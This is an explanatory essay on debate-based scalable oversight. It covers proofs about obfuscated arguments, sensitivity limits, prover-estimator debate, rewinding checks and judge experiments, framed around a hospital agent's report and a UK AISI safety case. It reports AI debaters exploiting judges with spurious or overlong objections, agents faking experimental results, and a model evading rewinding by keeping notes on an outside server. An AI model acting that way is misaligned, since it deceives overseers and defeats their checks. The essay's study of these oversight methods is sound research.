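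All of these results also assume that once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to one claim, the judge can settle it. This is easy when the claim is about a single gate in a circuit. Irving and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a debate about a proof thousands of pages long narrows to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might still be able to follow the logic, just as anyone can see that if all florps are glims and this is a florp, then it is a glim. They say that only experiments can show whether people do this reliably.

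Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers the case where people sometimes misjudge the last claim. He suggests assuming that they are wrong about at most a small share of questions, and letting Bob overturn that share of their answers. Alice then wins only if her argument holds up whichever answers Bob overturns.

The share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they face. They might be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters trained to win could learn to steer every debate towards that 1%. Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could measure the share when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Where they can't, developers could raise the assumed share until the method stops producing useful work and then lower it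 a little, though he admits that this isn't a very good solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions that debate needs.

Even a perfect judge needs evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. In a debate about the nurses' interviews, an opponent could narrow the dispute to a single phone call within a few rounds by claiming that the seventeenth nurse preferred the old letters. But nobody recorded the call, so the judge would have only one system's word against the other's.

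## How many pieces of evidence must be false for the conclusion to fail

An obfuscated argument works because one false step among many is enough to make its conclusion wrong, and neither debater can find that step. Other conclusions fail only if a large share of the claims supporting them are false. When such a conclusion is wrong, an opponent who checks claims at random will soon find a false one.

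Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that does social-science research. The agent says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept that conclusion if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 90 papers, and the agent says that 60 of them qualify. If the conclusion is false, at most 45 do, so the agent has misreported at least 15 of its 60. An overseer who picks one of the 60 at random and reads it carefully has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false report. After ten such checks, the chance is about 94%.

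Now suppose the agent lists 50 supporting papers out of 99. If one of the 50 is misreported, only 49 papers support the result, and it is overturned. An overseer who checks one of the 50 at random has a 2% chance of finding the misreported paper, and would have to read 47 of them to have a 94% chance of finding it.

Both calculations assume that the agent listed every relevant paper. If it left out 40 papers that disagree, the conclusion would be wrong even if all 60 supporting papers were sound, because 60 out of 130 isn't a majority. Li and colleagues require that people can easily confirm that a breakdown like this is valid, but confirming this one may take a separate literature search.

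### Putting a number on sensitivity

The sensitivity of a conclusion measures how easily errors in a few of its supporting claims could overturn it. Li and colleagues use a version called fractional block sensitivity, which gives each claim a weight. The weights in any set of claims whose errors would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the claims that meets this condition.

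If 60 of 90 papers support the conclusion, it takes 15 errors to overturn it, so each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/15 and ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 support it, one error overturns it, so each supporting paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all n steps to be right, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is n.

The overseer can also use the weights to choose which claims to check. If the overseer picks each claim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ, because the false claims have at least 1 of the total weight ρ. This matters when some claims are more important than others. Suppose the 90 papers are relevant only if the agent's data come from a random survey. That claim gets a weight of 1, which raises the total to 5. If the overseer checks the survey claim a fifth of the time and a random supporting paper otherwise, the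 check will find a false claim at least a fifth of the time. An overseer who picked evenly among the 61 claims would find a lie about the survey only once in 61 tries.

### A debate that rejects delicate arguments

Li and colleagues design a debate around this idea. Alice answers a question, breaks her answer down into smaller claims and says which of them are true. She loses if applying an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, to those judgments doesn't give her answer. Bob then calculates the sensitivity, and Alice loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob uses the weights to pick a claim at random, and Alice breaks that claim down in the same way. After an agreed number of levels, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

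Bob needs to know how the claims support the conclusion, but not which claim is false. Alice therefore gains no advantage from an obfuscated argument. She can still hide a single flaw among thousands of steps, but the argument's sensitivity will be over the limit.

However, a false answer often survives a single debate. Suppose a debate has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1-in-4 chance of picking a false claim at the first level, and the same chance at each of the next two. Alice therefore has at least a 1-in-64 chance of losing. By the deterrence condition, one debate would deter lying only if the loss were at least 63 times the gain, and training may rarely apply such a large penalty.

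The overseer can repeat the debate instead, and 191 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. If every breakdown has 90 claims, the complete argument has 729,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at no more than 191 of them. Alice writes out only 270 claims per debate, while doubly-efficient debate would require her to write out the whole argument.

An honest Alice wins every repetition of the debate if she knows the answers, can find a breakdown below the limit, and faces a judge who is always right. But if judges wrongly reject even 1% of true claims, she has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 repetitions. The overseer could ask three people about each final claim and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, that lowers her chance of losing at least one repetition to about 6%.

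### The fewest judgements that could be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it gets only yes-or-no judgements from people. Their proof applies even to a checker who sees the whole argument, has Bob's honest help, and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. To be right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, this checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels. For three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that is 58, so the 191 repetitions are about three times the minimum.

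The proof works because the false claims can be in many different places. Whatever questions the checker tends to ask, there is some set of false claims that overturns the conclusion and that those questions mostly miss. For example, if 60 of 90 papers support the conclusion, false claims about any 15 of those 60 are enough to overturn it.

The minimum applies to one particular argument, and Alice may have another for the same conclusion that has a wider margin and takes fewer judgements to check. The proof also assumes that each final claim concerns a different question and that the answers are independent of one another.

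An overseer can manage with far fewer look-ups if the answers follow a known kind of pattern. Chen and colleagues consider answers that come from a polynomial, a formula built from powers of a variable. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If there are trillions of points to choose from, a false set of answers will almost certainly be wrong at a randomly chosen one, so a single look-up is enough. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be rewritten as a polynomial, though their overseer must be able to look up the polynomial's value at points that match no entry in the database. Nobody has such a formula for human judgement, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that such methods could be adapted to people, because one would need to "read the code" behind their judgements.

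### Betting on where the mistakes are

The sensitivity limit grew out of an earlier method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim down as before. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, with more points for larger errors. At the last level, a human judgement shows how far off Bob was.

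Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true but that one is certainly false, so the conclusion is wrong. Whichever claim Alice picks will probably be true, in which case Bob's probability is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gets little reward for an argument that would have won an ordinary debate.

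An honest Alice also needs protection, because if her argument is delicate, a dishonest Bob can deny a true conclusion by making each probability slightly too low, leaving no large error for her to point out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires stability, which means that if the probability of each claim shifts by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most ρε. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. Stability is the same quantity as the sensitivity in Li and colleagues, so ρ is 4 here.

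The guarantee is weaker than Li and colleagues' in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get some wrong. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds a good reply to it. In Li and colleagues' debate, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

Prover-estimator debate also works only when an argument is broken into a few claims at each level. The bound on Bob's work grows more than eightfold with each claim added to a level, so a list of 90 papers is far too long. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing one requires already knowing the right answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find it.

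An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long reading passages, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. The two either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that gave the judge no useful information, and didn't learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size isn't the only reason, and that training doesn't reliably find the theory's recommended strategies. But their debaters began as copies of a model with only a billion parameters, and they trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts instead of to win the game. This is a good reason not to assume that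 the guarantee holds after training, but it is weak evidence about the behavior of much larger models.

### Checking without an honest opponent

All these debates need one honest side. Chen and colleagues remove that requirement for robust computations, whose results hold even if a small share of the outside answers they use are wrong.

Suppose a model has judged the 90 papers and combined its judgements by an agreed procedure. It sends the overseer a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from its full list of answers. The model can't feasibly find another list with the same code. It then provides a cryptographic proof that applying the procedure to that list gives the claimed result. The overseer asks to see twelve answers chosen at random and has people check them. If the result is false, about a sixth of the 90 answers must be wrong, so the chance that all twelve are correct is about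 11%. Without the fingerprint, the model could change its answers once the overseer had chosen which papers to check, for example by answering truthfully about paper 17 and moving its false report to paper 52.

Each of these checks has a one-in-six chance of finding an error, compared with one in four in Li and colleagues' debate, because the overseer samples from all 90 papers instead of the 60 that support the conclusion. Li and colleagues describe this kind of robustness as a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight.

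When a result depends on every answer, the overseer must check them all. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to expect robustness when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could change doesn't mean much. They suggest making fragile tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how widely this works. It won't help if everyone shares the same misconception.

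Their method also requires a full description of the computation in advance, so it can confirm that a model followed a known procedure but can't assess work that nobody knows how to specify. Li and colleagues' debate is more flexible because Alice makes up the breakdown as she goes, and only the rule for combining claims is fixed.

### Restoring the model and asking again

In October 2026 Guan and colleagues, including Kalai and Xi from the same project, replaced the fingerprint with rewinding. The overseer saves the model's state once its answers are fixed and restores that state before asking about each paper, so earlier questions can't affect the model's response.

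This needs no cryptography. Cryptographic proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for the prover to solve, and Guan and colleagues note that recent discoveries by AI systems are putting such assumptions under scrutiny. Their guarantee holds even against a model with unlimited computing power. When they converted an existing cryptographic proof system to use rewinding, the prover also ran about twice as fast.

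One test of the method used handwritten digits. A small classifier predicted the digit from six pixels of an image and was right 59% of the time. The computation combined many such predictions for one image and accepted a digit, such as 5, if more than half of them were for that digit. The overseer needed a median of 74 to 80 look-ups, whether there were 256 predictions or 67 million.

The number of answers to check hardly changes with the size of the computation, because it depends on the share of answers that must be wrong to change the result. That share was about 31%. If 31% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 77 randomly chosen answers are all correct is less than one in two trillion.

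Reducing the overseer's work increased the model's. At the largest sizes, the model took about 60 times as long to produce the answers and the proof as to run the computation alone. The overseer's own work took longer than running the computation until there were about seven million glimpses. At 67 million, it took an eighth as long. These timings understate the benefit for human oversight, because the experiment looked the guesses up in a table, which takes almost no time. The number of look-ups would matter far more if each answer required a person's judgement.

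The test was also easy, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the result was already fairly robust. They acknowledge that an overseer could have estimated the majority from about as many random glimpses without the model. The method becomes necessary when a computation processes its answers further or when early answers determine later questions, and neither was true of the test.

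Rewinding fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. An agent with internet access could record each question on an outside server and read the record after every reset. The overseer would have to question the model in isolation and restore everything it can write to, including its source of random numbers. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although each restoration of a real model means copying its state.

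### What the hospital could accept

The conclusions in the hospital's report differ greatly in how many false results it would take to overturn them, and even a conclusion based on 10,000 observations is robust only if the margin is wide. The hospital's agent tested the small model on 10,000 letters and reported errors in 4.2% of them, compared with 5.1% for the large model. If the hospital trusts the figure for the large model, which it already uses, the small model is worse only if the agent hid at least 91 errors among the 9,580 letters it called correct. With 91 hidden errors, about 1 in 105 of those letters would contain one, so the hospital would need to check a little over 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding an error. If the agent had reported errors in 2% of letters, the wider margin would reduce that to 93 checks.

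All those checks would pass even if the agent had trained the model ten times and reported only the best run. If the claim that it reported every run is false, that alone could overturn the conclusion, so the hospital should always check that claim and use sampling only for the letters.

Suppose the report also says that none of the 10,000 letters gave a fatal dose. One misreported letter would make this false, so its sensitivity is 10,000, and the hospital would have to check 9,500 letters for a 95% chance of finding it. A debate with a limit on sensitivity would reject the claim even if it were true. This is a serious loss because safety often depends most on claims that something never happens. The hospital could accept a weaker claim about how often fatal doses occur, but a low average rate wouldn't protect every patient. It would do better to have a separate program compare every dose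 with the prescription before a letter goes out. Patients would then be harmed only if both the agent and the program failed, so the hospital could rely less on the agent's claim.

Mathematical proofs are just as sensitive to a single false step, but this does little harm when a computer can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Their suggestion doesn't cover close empirical results, such as a majority of 50 papers out of 99, or long chains of informal reasoning.

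Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their method errs on the side of safety when it rejects a correct but delicate argument. That is true if the argument is for doing something new. But the agent might give a correct but delicate argument that the large model already in use is dangerous. If the hospital rejects that argument, it will keep using a dangerous model.

A conclusion that rests on a single observation isn't sensitive in this sense. Suppose the agent reports that the small model once told a patient to take ten times the right dose. The conclusion that the small model can make such a mistake has a sensitivity of only 1, because there is just one claim to check. The hospital can check that claim by reading the letter, if somebody kept it.

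The nurses' interviews have the opposite problem. The agent reports that 31 of 40 nurses preferred the new letters, so the majority is real unless at least 11 of those 31 answers are false. The sensitivity is about 2.8, lower than in the 90-paper example. If that many answers were false, seven random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one, but the hospital can't do any checks because there are no recordings.

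## Debates about facts the judge cannot look up

In a debate about the nurses' interviews, Alice might say that the seventeenth nurse preferred the new letters, while Bob, who listened in on the call, might say that she preferred the old ones. The theoretical guarantees for debate assume that the judge can settle the last claim, but the judge can't settle this one because nobody recorded the call.

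If a dishonest debater can say everything an honest one would say, careful judging doesn't help. Suppose the judge believes Alice 70% of the time when she tells the truth. The judge hears the same words when she lies, so it also believes her 70% of the time then. If she lies half the time, the judge is right in 70% of the honest cases and 30% of the dishonest ones, which averages 50%. To do better than chance, the judge needs something that a liar finds harder to produce.

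### What the judge can still use

The judge can question the debaters separately about details, such as how long the nurse talked or which letter she mentioned first, and look for contradictions. This exposes a debater who makes up a story as they go. It fails when the lie is small, because Alice can describe the whole call truthfully and change only the nurse's preference. Some forms of debate also make contradictions hard to notice. UK AISI points out that a debater could define a term one way in one part of an argument and differently in another. A debater who does this is penalized under cross-examination but not in prover-estimator debate.

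A record from the time of the call is better evidence, as long as neither debater could have edited it. The phone company's list of calls could confirm that the call took place, but not what the nurse said.

Bob can also bring his own evidence. If Alice quotes half a sentence from a document, Bob can quote the other half. This works only if Bob has seen the same material and can show it to the judge. In the research frauds, one person controlled the data and could refuse to share it, so critics had to look for outside facts that contradicted the results.

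The judge can refuse to count a claim that nobody has supported. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes debates in which both sides must back factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. The judge may stay at 50-50 even if one side argued much better.

A losing debater can benefit if the judge retreats to 50% when a claim can't be checked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) scores each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to their answer. A dishonest debater whose answer is down to 10% would score −3.3. If they steer the debate towards an unrecorded phone call and the judge moves to 50%, they score −1, while the honest debater drops from −0.15 to −1. The judge should therefore ignore only the unsupported claim and decide on the remaining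 evidence, if there is any.

### When a few look-ups made things worse

Judges can often look up some facts but not all of them. A 2026 experiment tested this situation with three invented worlds, so that no judge could already know the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page about each world's countries, politics and history. The experimenter then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

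Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question three times, which produced 318 transcripts. Both debaters could read the page about the world, and each made three statements. Each judge saw only the transcript, but it could ask another copy of Llama whether the page supported a statement and get the answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

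| Look-ups allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | no result |

The larger judge made 28 mistakes with one look-up, up from 6 with none. The smaller judge's increase from 59 to 68 could be due to chance.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without look-ups but wrong with them, and found two causes. One was that the judge sometimes looked up a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and got the answer "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the page stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The answer should have been "not addressed", because the page said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute. Such mistakes accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

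In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion. This mistake accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. The hospital could make the same mistake if Bob argued that the small model was less accurate and mentioned that its letters were shorter. Confirming the length of the letters would not show whether they were accurate. A judge can guard against this by writing down, before each look-up, how a "yes" or a "no" would affect the answer to the question.

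The 0% error rate at 20 look-ups comes from only 39 transcripts. If the real rate were still 5.3%, as with five look-ups, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no mistakes in 39. The smaller judge couldn't handle 20 look-ups because the text grew too long for it.

The experimenter hesitates to call this a weakness of debate in general, because the wrong replies to look-ups may be a flaw in the set-up and the larger judge already made fewer of the reasoning mistakes. But they also doubt that even human-level judges would entirely stop misreading fact-checks or trusting someone for a true but irrelevant remark.

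The 1.9% error rate without look-ups may be too encouraging. In the sample debate round that the experimenter quotes, the dishonest side admitted that the blockaded country's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, and argued only about what this meant. A judge can weigh an argument like that without seeing the page. Judging would be much harder if a debater were willing to invent production figures.

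### Earlier experiments with trusted quotations

The best-known experiments on debate gave the judge a reliable link to the facts. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read, each about 28,000 characters long. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers to a question about it. Each could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. One round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story.

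"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from them, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote it.

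Judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, even with genuine quotations and months of practice, according to Bowman. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 with better AI debaters, and again the judges saw only short verified quotations. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. As the debaters became better at winning, the judges also became more accurate. The trend was the opposite in consultancy, but that comparison is weak because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge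 and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

Some of debate's advantage comes from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

A broader 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had similar results. It tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. For three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, and a tool confirmed that their quotations were in it. On these questions, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than when they answered alone, and better still when they could read the article themselves. On questions about subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judges,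 debate helped a little or not at all.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant instead argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer.

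These results suggest that debate is a good way for the hospital to find the important lines in a file that nobody has time to read. But a verified quotation proves only that the words are in the file, so an agent that invented the file will still mislead the judge.

### Judges with no source to consult

More recent experiments have tested people on real scientific questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued each side, citing sources the researchers supplied. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

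Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued against it. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19. Sceptics' final scores were 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem, because its debaters had no source text to quote. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

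The improvement is real progress, but the final score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that chance could explain both that gap and the gap between the two final scores. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that rise. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

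In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their study, a stronger model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

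Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate did not help, judges checked much less once a critic joined, and treated its objections as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the rule holds, debate should help least with claims like the one about the seventeenth nurse, where the judge has only testimony.

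### Debaters that learn to beat the judge

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate. Training could make the honest side better at explaining the truth, but it could also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

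The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials, when it could write as much as it liked, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but the limits also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to win with spurious objections even as the solutions became more accurate.

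In these experiments, a critic could mislead the judge even though the judge could see the whole solution. A judge who can't see the evidence would probably find spurious objections even harder to reject.

Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the prover in their experiment hardly learned at all, although they write that the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The prover's behaviour stayed almost identical to the original model's, and its average reward was around zero or below. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original one.

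### Accepting only what passes a check

An overseer can also decide in advance that arguments don't count as evidence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose this for a person questioning a single AI model, with no opposing debater. The person may ask for explanations, but only passed checks count towards accepting the claim. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out.

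In their example, a model proposes a conference schedule and says that the schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The model can't steer the organiser away from a conflict, because it doesn't control the list or which requirement is picked.

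The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by

1 − r(1 − f),

where f is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and r is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. If the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the evidence must reach 1/0.05, or 20. Suppose a check catches a false claim half the time, so f is 0.5. If the person never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes bring it to 32.

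Human mistakes can stop true claims from getting through. If r is 0.9, each pass divides the evidence by 0.55, and the organiser needs six passes. A true claim is certain to get through only if the person does all six checks correctly, which has a 53% chance. More checks would make it harder for both false and true claims to get through.

Random checks can also be a poor way to find a single flaw. With 100 requirements, one conflict and r at 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passes. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and find the conflict 99% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent.

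In the formula, f is 1 for the nurses' interviews, because no question about the seventeenth call can expose a lie about what the nurse said. Each answer therefore divides the evidence by 1, leaving it unchanged, so the claim is never accepted, however well the agent answers. Zhang and colleagues say that tasks whose evidence is unavailable fall outside their guarantees. They also stress that rejection doesn't mean the claim is false.

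Nobody has tested the method with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but the questioner didn't follow the prescribed checks. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of those answers. When they also told Sonnet that the questioner was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18. The difference could be due to chance.

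On harder questions, when Sonnet answered normally, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Haiku's acceptance of an answer after a round of questions was therefore no sign that the answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may not have known enough to check difficult claims and may have challenged only what it partly understood.

### A safety case for an agent that might fake its results

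A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular way. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking experimental data. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It does a week or two of human research in a run of perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

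The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent, because training by debate continues.
4. The remaining mistakes can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 2 depends most directly on evidence that the judge can check, because human judgement, or a model of it, settles the last question in each debate. If the judge can't tell a real table of results from an invented one, a debater may do well by inventing one. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and discusses biases and faulty reasoning at length. Missing evidence is a separate problem, because even a perfectly rational judge can't tell what an unrecorded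 experiment showed.

Claim 1 could be true without any checkable evidence, but that wouldn't be reassuring, because an agent can become very good at a game that rewards convincing lies. UK AISI similarly notes that exploring more strategies doesn't necessarily help if the reward is wrong. Claim 3 has the same weakness as claim 2, since the continued training uses the same kind of verdict.

Claim 4 depends partly on such evidence. The developers would have a specially trained version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and would use the paper only if it passed every time. But if the judge doesn't have the log that would expose faked data, repeating the debate may add little, just as adding checkers who miss the same errors adds little.

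The safety of the set-up also depends on how many bad actions sabotage takes. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad. If sabotage takes five bad actions, the chance of it is about 0.4%. If it takes only one, such as faking a table, the chance is 63%. UK AISI hopes to show that sabotage takes many actions, but a single invented result could mislead a reader who cannot check it.

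UK AISI says that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. But its set-up gives developers a chance to preserve evidence, because debaters also argue over the agent's individual actions while it works. Before resetting the data centre, the developers would have to copy the logs and result files to storage that the agent can't edit. An opposing debater could then show the judge that the agent had reported a table of results without running the experiment.
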